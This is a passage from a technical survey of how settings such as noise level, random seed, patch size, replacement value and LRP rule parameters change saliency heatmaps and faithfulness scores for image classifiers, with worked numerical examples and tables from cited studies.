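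Averaging the gradient over the noise gives exactly the gradient of the average output, so SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of a smoothed model, not of the original one. The last column lists the smoothed model's output, which is 0.35 with noise of 1, where the original model outputs 0. A user could check for such a difference without looking at a heatmap, by comparing the network's average output on the noisy copies with its output on the clean photograph. A large gap would be a warning, though a match wouldn't prove that the two models have the same gradient.

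This relationship holds only if the average keeps the signs of the gradients. Suppose a pixel has a gradient of +5 on half the copies and −5 on the other half. Averaging the gradients and then taking the absolute value gives 0, but taking absolute values before averaging gives 5. A common variant, SmoothGrad-Squared, squares the gradients before averaging, which also removes their signs. Mehrpanah and colleagues show that each noise level in this variant picks out a different band of frequencies, and that doubling the noise halves the frequency it picks out most strongly. They prove that the variant's maps can contradict each other when only the noise level changes, and warn that users are "tempted to look for hyperparameters" that give the explanation they expect.

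### How much noise the argument for averaging supports

The argument for SmoothGrad is that sharp local changes in the gradient are meaningless, so a local average is better. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) calls these fluctuations a convincing explanation of the noise in gradient maps. The argument works well for the ripple. If x rises by 0.1, a slope of 1 predicts the change in output almost correctly, while the prediction from a slope of −9 is absurd.

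But this only justifies enough noise to average out the ripples. Smilkov and colleagues demonstrated the fluctuations with noise of 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the recommended noise is 10 to 20 times as large, and it does more than average out ripples. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues found in *NoiseGrad* (2021) that this much noise is enough to push images across the network's decision boundary and significantly reduce its accuracy. They suspect that this is partly why SmoothGrad works, since the average then includes gradients from the boundary, where the output changes fastest. Those gradients may well be informative, but they are not small fluctuations around the original photograph.

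Strong noise also pushes pixel values outside the valid range, for example by making them darker than black. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, measured this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with 20% noise. Every photograph had some invalid values, and 12.62% of all values were invalid. The network was not trained on such values, so its gradients at those values are poor evidence of how it handles real photographs.

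*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that nobody can guarantee that the smoothed gradient represents the original faithfully, because nobody knows why the smoothing works. That seems too pessimistic about the mathematics, since the smoothed model is well defined. The concern is still fair, because that definition doesn't show that the smoothed model relies on the same features as the original network.

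Bykov and colleagues pasted handwritten digits onto random photographs, with the backgrounds spread evenly over the digits so that a network would gain nothing from using the backgrounds. On 256 test images, SmoothGrad with 20% noise raised the share of top-scoring pixels that fell on the digit from 0.73 to 0.83, but raised a faithfulness score only from 0.341 to 0.347. The noise made the maps look much better but hardly changed how well they predicted the network's behaviour. This is one score on one artificial dataset. Bykov and colleagues had picked 20% because it usually gave the best results in their experiments, so if anything the comparison favours SmoothGrad.

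### Agreement between retrained networks

Another argument for noise is that it makes a map depend less on chance differences in training. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2025) studied how much a map changes when the network learns from different examples of the same kind.

Their theory compares two training sets of N images that differ in a single image. The stability error is the largest effect that this difference can have, on average over the randomness of training, on how far a map lies from the typical map. For the raw gradient, they prove an upper bound B, which shrinks as N grows. For SmoothGrad, the bound is

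stability error ≤ B · (A/σ)^(1/(βc + 1))

Here A depends on the sizes of the network's weights, β on how abruptly the slope of the training loss can change, and c on the size of the training steps. The bound falls as the noise increases. The paper's introduction describes this as an improvement by a factor of 1/σ, which is accurate only when βc is close to 0. If βc is 1, doubling the noise divides the bound by about 1.4. When σ is smaller than A, the bound is higher than the one for the raw gradient, so the theory does not guarantee any improvement from very small amounts of noise.

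The cost is that the map moves away from the raw gradient. For an image with m pixel values, the average distance is at most

Λ · σ · √m

where Λ again depends on the weights. This is an upper limit, so it allows the distance to grow in proportion to the noise without showing that it does. The proof also requires neurons whose slope changes gradually, and the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1. In the single-ReLU example, moving x to −0.001 means that noise of only 0.01 lifts the smoothed gradient from 0 to 0.46. Moving x even closer to 0 gives the same jump with even less noise, so no limit proportional to σ can hold.

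The experiments are therefore more informative than the bounds. Ye and Farnia trained pairs of networks on separate parts of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and of ImageNet. As the noise increased, the maps of the two networks moved closer together and both moved further from the raw gradients. Averaging also shrinks the numbers in a map, which reduces the distance between two maps even if their patterns stay the same. The team therefore also measured structural similarity, which compares the maps as pictures, and the overlap between the 500 highest-scoring pixels of each map. These are the results for gradient maps on 512 ImageNet test images, with 15% noise and 100 samples:

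| Networks compared | Similarity, raw | Similarity, smoothed | Overlap, raw | Overlap, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet-50s, separate sets of 500,000 images | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Two ResNet-50s, different training recipes | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| ResNet-50 and Swin-T, a transformer | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.100 |

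The overlap is the number of pixels in both top groups divided by the number in at least one of them. The overlaps in the first row correspond to about 57 shared pixels out of 500 without noise and 109 with it. Two random selections of 500 pixels from a 224 × 224 image would share about five. Smoothing therefore nearly doubles the number of shared pixels, but almost four-fifths of the top pixels still differ between two networks of the same design.

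The overlap rose for every method and pair of networks in the study, but structural similarity fell from 0.268 to 0.242 for integrated gradients on Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T.

Ye and Farnia describe the result as a trade-off between stability and "fidelity", which they define in a footnote as closeness to the raw gradient map. This is different from faithfulness, meaning how accurately the map shows what the model relied on. If a score levels off, as in the earlier "dog" example, a smoothed map could be more faithful even though it is further from the raw gradient.

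A noise level that keeps heatmaps stable when the network is retrained does not necessarily make them faithful. An edge detector ignores the network, so its maps would stay the same after any retraining. Two networks trained on different photographs may also rely on different pixels. Faithful maps should then differ, and a noise level that makes them agree hides a real difference between the networks.

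Ye and Farnia conclude that the right noise level depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to know why one particular network misclassified a photograph needs a map that is sensitive to that network, so less noise is better. A scientist who uses networks to find out which parts of an eye photograph indicate anaemia wants a result that would still hold if the network were retrained, so more noise is better. This is good advice, partly because people can state their purpose before they see any map. However, it doesn't specify how much noise to use, and the advice for the engineer assumes that the raw gradient is a good guide to why the network made the mistake.

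### Setting the noise without looking at maps

NoiseGrad, the method of Bykov and colleagues, adds noise to the network instead of the photograph. It multiplies every weight by a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, computes a map, repeats this with new random numbers and averages the maps. The user sets σ by measuring accuracy. If ACC(σ) is the accuracy with noise σ, and chance is the accuracy of random guessing, the relative drop is

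AD(σ) = 1 − (ACC(σ) − chance) / (ACC(0) − chance)

The rule is to choose the noise level σ that reduces the gap between the network's accuracy and chance by about 5%. For a network with ten equally common classes and 90% accuracy, chance is 10% and the gap is 80 points, so the user raises the noise until accuracy falls by 4 points, to 86%.

Anyone can apply this rule without seeing a heatmap, and two researchers with the same network and test images should arrive at nearly the same value. But the 5% figure was chosen using heatmaps. The appendix of *NoiseGrad* plots accuracy drop against how well the maps located the pasted digits, for several network designs, and localisation peaked at a drop of about 5%. Plausibility therefore still influenced the rule, but only once, when the figure was set, and not each time someone applies it. The images used to set it had backgrounds that were useless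 to the network, so the calibration can't show whether 5% suits networks that rely on backgrounds.

On the pasted digits, NoiseGrad scored slightly higher than SmoothGrad on both localisation (0.835 against 0.826) and faithfulness (0.364 against 0.347). NoiseGrad averages its maps over many altered networks, so they too describe something other than the user's network.

Zhou and colleagues set the noise separately for each pixel, so that the noisy value stays within the valid range with a chosen confidence. At their recommended confidence of 95%, and with pixel values from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel gets noise of about 0.22, a dark pixel of 0.1 gets about 0.045, and a black pixel gets none. This removes most of the out-of-range values. The user chooses a confidence level instead of a noise level. Part of the evidence for the method is again a set of example maps.

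Mehrpanah and colleagues propose choosing the noise level whose frequency band best matches the network's mixture of frequencies. Alternatively, they propose averaging SmoothGrad-Squared over all noise levels between 0 and 1, which avoids picking one. Someone still has to choose how much weight each level gets, just as someone has to choose the distribution of baselines in expected gradients. They chose equal weights for simplicity.

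### Changing the network to get cleaner maps

A researcher can also get cleaner maps by training a different network. Smilkov and colleagues suggested this in 2017 for situations with "a premium on legibility". They added noise to the training images of a digit classifier and of Inception, a large image classifier, and found that the maps became sharper. Judging by eye, they found the most coherent maps when they trained with noise and then applied SmoothGrad.

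Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured considerably more. They used adversarial training, which trains a network on images with small changes designed to fool it. To some of these networks they also added a block that blurs the network's internal feature maps slightly after its first stage. The table compares the raw gradient maps of the three kinds of network. ImageNette is a subset of ImageNet with ten classes, and the ratings run from 1 to 5:

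| Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Concentration on few pixels, CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Change in map relative to change in output, CIFAR-10 (lower is better) | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Perturbation test, CIFAR-10 (higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
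| Rating: gives sufficient information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Rating: makes me trust the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

Adversarial training concentrated the maps on fewer pixels, and the maps changed less when the team added noise to the photographs. But they became less stable relative to the network's output. The blurring reduced this problem, though the ordinary networks still did better than either alternative on all three datasets. The gains on the perturbation test are hard to interpret because each column shows results for a different network. If one network's output falls faster when pixels are removed, its maps will score higher even if they rank the pixels no better.

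These maps also come from different models, so a clean map of the 66.6% classifier does little to explain the 96.3% one. There is still good reason to use adversarial training, which raised accuracy on deliberately manipulated CIFAR-10 images from 4.8% to 54.3%. Anyone who deploys the resulting network can fairly explain it with its own maps.

The ratings came from 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, who did not know which network had produced each map. In a side-by-side comparison, 58% found the maps from the blurred network the most comprehensible, and one student commented that such a map "better matches the object". The students rated maps for CIFAR-10 and for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. On both datasets, the ordinary network was about ten percentage points more accurate than the other two, but the students trusted its classifications least.

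## Random seeds, patch sizes and sample counts across seven methods

Many attribution methods also have more mundane settings, such as patch size, number of samples or random seed. Changing one of these can greatly alter the heatmap of a single photograph while hardly affecting the method's average score over a dataset. A researcher can therefore report an accurate average and still choose which heatmaps to print as figures.

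### One setting at a time

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, ran the broadest controlled study of such settings. They used seven methods. Four are familiar from earlier sections: the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. The other three change parts of the photograph and observe the output:

- **Sliding patch**, also called occlusion, covers one square of the photograph with grey and records how far the class probability falls. It then moves the square a few pixels and repeats.
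- **LIME**, the method from the husky example, greys out random combinations of segments and estimates each segment's contribution from the resulting probabilities.
- **Meaningful perturbation** looks for the smallest area whose blurring destroys the class score. It gives each pixel a value m between 0 (untouched) and 1 (fully blurred), then adjusts these values in small steps to minimise λ · Σm plus the class probability of the partly blurred photograph, where λ sets the penalty for blurring a larger area. The final values of m are the heatmap.

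The team tested two ordinary networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and adversarially trained versions of both, which they call robust. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four networks classified correctly. For each photograph they compared a reference map with maps that differed in one setting. The table gives the average structural similarity (1 means identical) from the supplement to *SAM*, and the similarity for the worst single photograph on the ordinary ResNet-50:

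| Setting | Reference | Compared with | ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 | Worst photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, samples | 50 | 100, 200, 500, 800 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| Sliding patch, width in pixels | 29 | 5, 17, 41, 53 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Sliding patch, width in pixels | 53 | 52, 54 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| LIME, random seed | 0 | 1 to 4 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Meaningful perturbation, random seed | 0 | 1 to 4 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

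For the worst of the 1,735 photographs, changing the blur radius of meaningful perturbation from 10 to 5 or 30 gave a similarity of 0.09, and so did doubling LIME's samples from 500 to 1,000. The averages are a better guide to what a user should expect. But LIME maps that differ only in their seed have an average similarity of 0.56, which is low given that users have no reason to prefer one seed to another.

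Taking more samples can reduce the variation that some of these settings cause. SmoothGrad maps made with the usual 50 samples differ measurably from those made with more, but the random error of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so 800 samples leave a quarter of the error that 50 do. Adding samples should also reduce LIME's dependence on the seed.

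More computation doesn't reliably help meaningful perturbation, because the seed determines where the search starts and different starts can lead to different masks. On one photograph of a couch, ResNet-50's mask looked stable at steps 379 and 409 but noisy at step 449. By default, the search stops at step 300.

Heatmaps do not converge to a limit as patch size changes. Bansal and colleagues placed a tennis ball on a black background and found that patches much smaller than the ball gave a blank map, since covering a small part of the ball hardly changed the prediction. Patches much larger than the ball gave a highlight larger than the ball, because a larger patch touches the ball from more positions. A patch 53 pixels wide touches a ball 19 pixels wide at 71 horizontal positions, compared with 23 for a patch 5 pixels wide. The right patch size depends on the size of the object, which the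 user would have to judge by looking at the photograph.

The colour or texture of the patch also matters, as the husky in the snow showed. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) studied a network that marks flooded areas in radar images, where water looks dark. They replaced patches in five ways and measured how much each replacement lowered the predicted probability of water elsewhere in the flooded area. In one group of images, mostly of wide rivers, filling patches with the average land value made the land count as evidence against water. Filling them with the darkest value in the image made the same land count as strong evidence for water, generally stronger than the water itself. Someone who saw only one of the two maps would not know from it that the sign could reverse. The darkest value resembles water, so this fill added false water to the land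 instead of just removing information.

### Averages that hide the changes

Bansal and colleagues also checked whether the settings affected three common scores. Localisation error measures how badly a map locates the main object. Deletion is a perturbation test that removes pixels by blacking them out. Insertion does the reverse and adds the highest-scoring pixels to a black image, which should make the class probability rise quickly.

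The scores for a single photograph varied a lot. On the ordinary networks, the standard deviation of the localisation error was about half its average. Changing the patch width by one pixel left ResNet-50's maps almost identical, but the error still had a standard deviation of 0.12 around an average of 0.46.

The results were different when averaged over the whole dataset. According to the paper's introduction, some settings cause up to 10 times more variation in accuracy than others, but the gaps in its insertion results are larger. Changing the number of segments in LIME moved the average insertion score 130.5 times as much as changing the seed. For meaningful perturbation, changing the number of steps moved the score 74 times as much as changing the seed, and changing the blur radius moved it 16.6 times as much.

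The seed looks harmless in this comparison because it helps some photographs and hurts others. Here are invented insertion scores for three photographs:

| Photograph | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Car | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Bird | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The average is the same in every column, although every score changes. A researcher could truthfully report 0.6 and then print the heatmaps for the dog from seed 1, the car from seed 2 and the bird from seed 3, whose scores average 0.9. Readers would take these heatmaps as typical of the method.

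For LIME on ResNet-50, changing the seed gave each photograph's insertion score a standard deviation of about 0.042. If the changes are independent across 1,735 photographs, their average has a standard deviation of 0.042/√1735, or about 0.001, which is too small to show in a results table with two decimals. Changing the number of segments affects the average more because it tends to move many photographs' scores in the same direction.

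If scores are normally distributed, the best of five seeds beats the average by about 1.16 standard deviations, which would raise LIME's insertion score only slightly, from 0.72 to 0.77. Localisation varies much more and is closer to what people notice when they look at a map, so choosing seeds by eye could make a paper's figures look considerably better than the method's typical output.

### Steadier maps from robust networks

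The robust networks gave steadier maps for SmoothGrad and meaningful perturbation, and their three scores varied 2.4 times less on average. But they had no consistent advantage for LIME, and the robust ResNet-50's sliding-patch maps were less steady than the standard version's when the patch size changed a lot. Bansal and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes a network insensitive to small changes in individual pixels, but not to the loss of whole regions. Adversarial training also reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.6% to 56.3%.

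Heatmaps can be steady without being faithful, and Subhash and colleagues list robustness and faithfulness as separate properties. They define robustness in terms of changes to the input, and point out that it depends partly on how sharply the model's own function curves. When only an explanation setting changes, the model and photograph stay the same, so any change in the map must come from the method. If the setting is meaningless, like a seed, two conflicting maps can't both be accurate. Conflicting maps made with different patch sizes could both be accurate, because hiding a dog's eye has a different effect from hiding its head.

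So if a map changes across seeds, that is good evidence against it, but steadiness is only weak evidence that a map is good. Some photographs in the study contained objects so large that even a 53-pixel patch barely affected ResNet-50's prediction. Their maps were almost blank at every patch size, which made them steady but useless. These maps may also have raised ResNet-50's average similarity for sliding patches.

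In the comparisons on ResNet-50, LIME had the least steady maps but the best insertion and deletion scores. SmoothGrad's maps were steadier (0.79 against LIME's 0.56), but its insertion score was only 0.20, compared with LIME's 0.72. A user who chose SmoothGrad for its steadiness would therefore have chosen the method with much worse scores. The comparison is rough because the team varied different settings for the two methods, and these scores may favour methods that rate whole regions over methods that rate single pixels.

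How stable a network's heatmaps are also depends on the attribution method. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared heatmaps of chest X-rays before and after the final stage of training. They used 2,430 images that three networks classified correctly both times. They tested LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two related methods that combine a network's internal feature maps with gradients. The highlighted areas overlapped most for InceptionV3 with LayerCAM (0.78, against 0.70 for DenseNet201), but most for DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++ (0.69 against 0.64). A developer could therefore present InceptionV3 as the network with the most stable explanations by reporting only the LayerCAM results.

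### The method as one more setting

The choice of method, such as LayerCAM or Grad-CAM++, or LIME or SmoothGrad, gives a researcher another degree of freedom. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how much this choice matters by comparing LIME, the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by testing combinations of features. They used either enough samples for the explanations to stabilize or far more than earlier papers had recommended, so sampling error probably explains little of the disagreement.

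On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP's rankings of the regions had a correlation of 0.90. This probably overstates their agreement, because the regions came from hand-drawn outlines of objects, and a typical photograph has only a few. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001, about what unrelated rankings would give. On news texts, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.

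Much of this disagreement arises because some methods multiply by the input, or by its difference from a baseline, and others don't. On a dataset of criminal defendants, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and the gradient multiplied by the input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Only the second pair includes the multiplication. In the earlier two-pixel model, f = 3 − 3a + b with a black, the gradient ranks a first, but the gradient multiplied by the input gives it 0. Sarpong and Commey argue that it is usually wrong to ask which of two such explanations is correct, because the methods rest on different assumptions. That seems right for these pairs, but a researcher can still choose the assumptions after seeing the maps.

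Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 researchers and practitioners to choose between conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Participants cited a method's theory or publication date in 33% of cases, and said that one explanation matched intuition better in 32%. One participant rejected an explanation because it "seems unlikely that all features contributed to a positive classification". Of 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, only two said they would use a measure such as faithfulness to resolve them. The sample is small, but some participants did choose explanations by plausibility.

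Other choices can matter more than the method. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, tested many combinations of components for methods that cover parts of an image. How the image was divided into segments had a significant effect on a measure of quality, but the formula that turns the outputs into scores, which papers tend to focus on, had little effect.

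### What sensitivity can't settle

These measurements don't show that anyone chose a setting for its looks. LIME's maps would vary with the seed even if every researcher used the same one. A sensitivity study also doesn't identify the right value, because a difference between the maps from two patch sizes isn't by itself a reason to prefer either size.

Researchers can compare setting values more directly with training-data attribution methods. These methods score training examples instead of pixels, estimating how much each example influenced a particular output. Researchers can test the scores by retraining the model on random subsets of the data and checking whether the outputs change as predicted. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* with 50 retrained models per experiment, on digits, photographs and text.

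Most of the methods were sensitive to at least one setting. A common method, influence functions, computes

score = −∇f · (H + λI)⁻¹ · ∇L

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the model's weights, ∇L is the gradient of the training example's loss, and H describes how the total training loss curves. The user sets λ, the regularisation, to keep the inverse from exploding. In a direction where the curvature is only 0.0001, a λ of 0.0001 multiplies the gradient by 5,000, while a λ of 0.01 multiplies it by 99. In a direction with a curvature of 1, both multiply it by about 1. A small λ therefore lets nearly flat directions dominate the scores. In one version of the method, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

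The best values differed between datasets and models, and the settings also interacted. TRAK, for example, compresses the gradients to save computation. Earlier work had found, puzzlingly, that keeping more detail made TRAK worse, but Wang and colleagues found that more detail helped once they also adjusted λ. Varying one setting at a time, as Bansal and colleagues did, would not have revealed this.

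Retraining dozens of models for every candidate value requires too much computation for most users, so Wang and colleagues derived an indicator that needs only the trained model. It lies between 0 and 1, and the user picks the λ for which its average is closest to 0.5. This λ generally did well in the retraining test and was often close to the best value. The team chose 0.5 because it worked across their experiments, but 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well, so a user would gain little by adjusting the target.

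## Choosing settings by a faithfulness score

Researchers can choose settings by a faithfulness score instead of by eye. For heatmaps, the score usually comes from a perturbation test, which replaces the pixels that a map ranks highest and records how the model's output changes. This is better than judging by eye because nobody has to decide in advance what the map should highlight. But the test has settings of its own, and defensible changes to them can change which rule or method scores best.

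### How a perturbation test works

The most common form of the test is called deletion. It has five steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for a photograph and rank the pixels by score.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with something meant to carry no information, such as black.
3. Run the altered photograph through the model and record the output for the class.
4. Replace the next pixels in the ranking, run the model again, and continue to a chosen stopping point.
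5. Average the recorded outputs, which gives the area under the curve of output against pixels removed.

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, write the score as

deletion = (1/L) · Σ f(x with its k highest-ranked pixels replaced), summed over k = 1 to L

where f is the output for the class and L is the number of pixels replaced by the end. A low score is good. Suppose a photograph has a "dog" output of 10 and consists of four regions. Removing them in the order of one map gives outputs of 4, 2, 1 and 0, which average 1.75. The order of another map gives 9, 7, 3 and 0, which average 4.75. The first map did better at finding the regions that the output depended on.

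Insertion starts from a picture made entirely of the replacement and puts the original pixels back, beginning with the highest-ranked. Here a high average is good. If the test covers the whole picture, insertion produces the same pictures as deletion that starts with the lowest-ranked pixels. Some papers, including *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) and *Learn to Rank* (2026), subtract the deletion score from the insertion score to get a single number.

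The wolf and husky classifier shows the appeal of the test. Removing the snow should lower its "wolf" output, and removing the animal's face should not, so a map that highlights the snow should score well even if the researcher expected to see a face. But the result depends on what replaces the pixels, as LIME's explanations of the husky did. Other choices matter too:

| Setting of the test | Common choices |
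|---|---|
| Replacement value | Black, the average colour, random noise, a blurred copy |
| Pixels per step | One pixel, a row's worth, a whole segment |
| Stopping point | 15% of the pixels, the whole picture, or the step at which the prediction changes |
| Output | The raw class score, the class probability, accuracy over many photographs |
| Summary | The area under the curve, or the correlation between the scores removed and the fall in output |

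Every replacement value has a drawback. As with baselines, a fixed colour doesn't change pixels that are already that colour. Gevaert and colleagues point out that a large patch of one colour can also preserve the outline of what it covers. Random noise destroys the content but adds fine speckle that the training photographs lack. Blurring avoids the speckle but may leave some of the content.

Step size is also a compromise. According to *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024), small steps require many runs of the model, and altering only one or a few pixels at a time can fool a network the way an adversarial attack does. Large steps give coarse curves that are hard to tell apart.

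### Searching for the best gamma

Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, used numerical scores to choose γ in LRP's gamma rule, where a larger γ gives more weight to positive contributions. They divided the layers of the image network VGG-13 into four groups (early, middle and late convolutional layers, and fully connected layers) and tried six values of γ for each group: 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 10. They tested all 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations on two versions of the network, for a total of 2,592 tests.

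The two versions compute the same function. The original contains batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the outputs of neurons. Once training is over, this rescaling is fixed, so a researcher can fold it into the weights of a neighbouring layer. LRP can produce different maps before and after the folding, so whether to fold is another explanation setting. Folding had a large effect on which γ gave the most faithful maps in the early layers.

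Pahde and colleagues scored the maps in five ways:

- **Faithfulness:** how far the output fell in a perturbation test with blur as the replacement.
- **Localisation:** how well the map matched boxes that people had drawn around the object.
- **Complexity:** how strongly the map concentrated on few pixels.
- **Robustness:** how little the map changed when the photograph changed slightly.
- **Randomisation:** how much the map differed from the map for a randomly chosen other class.

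The best γ depended on the layer and on the score. Robustness was affected only by γ in the early layers, while randomisation depended mostly on γ in the fully connected layers. A high γ in the early layers worked well for all three of the other scores, faithfulness, localisation and complexity. It also made the maps less noisy, so in this case choosing by these scores led to roughly the setting a person would have picked by eye.

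This gives the visual choice some support, but less than three separate confirmations would, because only the perturbation score tests the heatmap against the network's behaviour. Localisation measures agreement with human annotation, and therefore plausibility, as it did for Kohlbrenner and colleagues. The complexity score favours the clean, concentrated heatmaps that people like, whether or not the network's evidence is concentrated.

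The same paper compares fixed LRP rules on VGG-16, using photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. These are the results with batch normalisation folded in. The two composites use the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers:

| Score | α1β0 everywhere | Composite with α1β0 | Composite with α2β1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (higher is better) | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Top pixels inside the box (higher is better) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
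| Share of score inside the box (higher is better) | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Concentration (higher is better) | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Sensitivity to small changes in the photograph (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Similarity to the map for another class (lower is better) | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

Using the α1β0 rule in every layer produces the same map for every class, as Sixt and colleagues had found. Yet this rule has the best robustness score and ties for first place on one of the localisation scores. It is only 0.03 behind the composites on the perturbation test, so a method with a serious fault can still get a respectable faithfulness score.

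Even the two localisation scores rank the rules differently. One takes as many top-ranked pixels as the box contains and counts how many fall inside it, and the other adds up the pixel scores inside the box. Using α1β0 everywhere does better than the α2β1 composite on the first score but worse on the second, although both scores use the same boxes. A researcher can therefore support a favourite rule by choosing which score to report.

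Tuning for concentration can favour less faithful maps. On another network, DenseNet-121, folding in the batch normalisation raised the faithfulness of the α1β0 maps from 0.15 to 0.31 but lowered their concentration from 0.66 to 0.62. Pahde and colleagues explain that many of the original maps focused on small groups of pixels that did not represent the model's behaviour.

Later work automates the search. *EVO-LRP* (2025) finds a separate value for every layer with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly generates new candidates from the most successful ones to maximise whichever scores the user selects. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) picks a combination of LRP rules for each of three models of cell data by masking genes and measuring the effect. It ranks the genes using independent sets of cells, which helps guard against a ranking that fits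 only the cells it came from. Using independent sets can't correct for a fault in the masking, because the fault would affect every set.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* optimises the insertion and deletion areas directly. A map made this way should do well on those areas by construction, so a good result is weak evidence that the map is faithful in any wider sense. But the paper also varies the perturbations used in the evaluation and tests the best methods with a different score, the smallest deletion that changes the predicted class.

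### A rule with nothing to tune

Another way out is to design an attribution method that has no settings. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, propose a version of LRP that they say needs no hyperparameters. Instead of repairing the basic rule's division by totals close to zero with ε, γ or α and β, their rule drops the division. An input xᵢ receives

(1/M) · wᵢⱼ · xᵢ · (score of neuron j)

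from each neuron j it feeds, where wᵢⱼ is the weight and M is the number of inputs to that neuron. The input's score is the sum of these amounts, multiplied by the fraction of the next layer's neurons that it feeds.

Dropping the division can give unequal scores to pixels that contribute equally. In a very small network, let h₁ = 3x₁ and h₂ = x₂, with output f = h₁ + 3h₂ = 3x₁ + 3x₂. When both pixels are 1, each contributes 3 to the output of 6. Leaving out constant factors, the new rule gives h₁ a score of 1 × 3 × 6 = 18 and h₂ a score of 3 × 1 × 6 = 18. It then multiplies these by the first-layer weights, 3 and 1, so pixel 1 gets 54 and pixel 2 gets 18. The basic rule gives both pixels 3, because it divides by the neurons' outputs of 3 and 1. Without the division, the new rule counts a neuron's output twice, first when it scores the neuron and again when it multiplies that score by the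 weights and pixels that produced the output.

Nyiri and Gibaru tested their rule by keeping only the top-ranked inputs of each picture and setting the rest to zero. On photographs of cats and dogs, a network given the 15% of inputs their rule ranked highest was right 81% of the time, compared with 62% for the best of the other LRP versions, which used common settings such as γ = 0.25 and α2β1. The difference is large, but this insertion test used only one replacement value, and the other versions might have done better with tuned settings or another replacement.

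The user also still has to choose whether to rank pixels by their signed scores or by absolute values, and the two rankings gave different accuracies. In networks with skip connections, where a layer's input bypasses some layers and rejoins the output later, the rule needs an extra rescaling step to prevent visible artefacts.

Their other test compares the top pixels with outlines of the object. The match was good for "anemone fish" and poor for "ice cream". They attribute the poor match to the network relying on something other than the ice cream. They may be right, and they acknowledge that the outlines reflect a human view. But the test can't reveal a bad method if they treat a good match as evidence for the method and blame a poor match on the network.

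### One model, two best rankings

Removing every setting from the attribution method would still leave the settings of the test. Take the model

f = 3a + 2b

with a = 0.5 and b = 1, so the output is 3.5. The test removes one pixel, records the output, then removes the other and records it again. Suppose it replaces pixels either with zero or with an average training picture in which a is 0 and b is 0.8:

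| Replacement (a, b) | Fall from removing a | Fall from removing b | Deletion score, a first | Deletion score, b first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (0, 0) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Average picture (0, 0.8) | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.80 | 2.35 |

Lower scores are better, so the best ranking puts b first when the replacement is zero and a first when it is the average picture. The gradient ranks a first, because 3 is more than 2, so it does better with the average picture. The gradient multiplied by the input ranks b first, because 2 × 1 is more than 3 × 0.5, so it does better with zero. The model is too simple for approximation error to explain this disagreement.

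In any linear model, replacing feature xᵢ with rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), and the best deletion order runs from the largest drop to the smallest. This drop is also the feature's integrated-gradients score when the baseline is r. A researcher who uses the same image as the baseline and as the replacement will therefore always get the best possible deletion score on a linear model. Sturmfels and colleagues had suspected that their blurred baseline had such an advantage.

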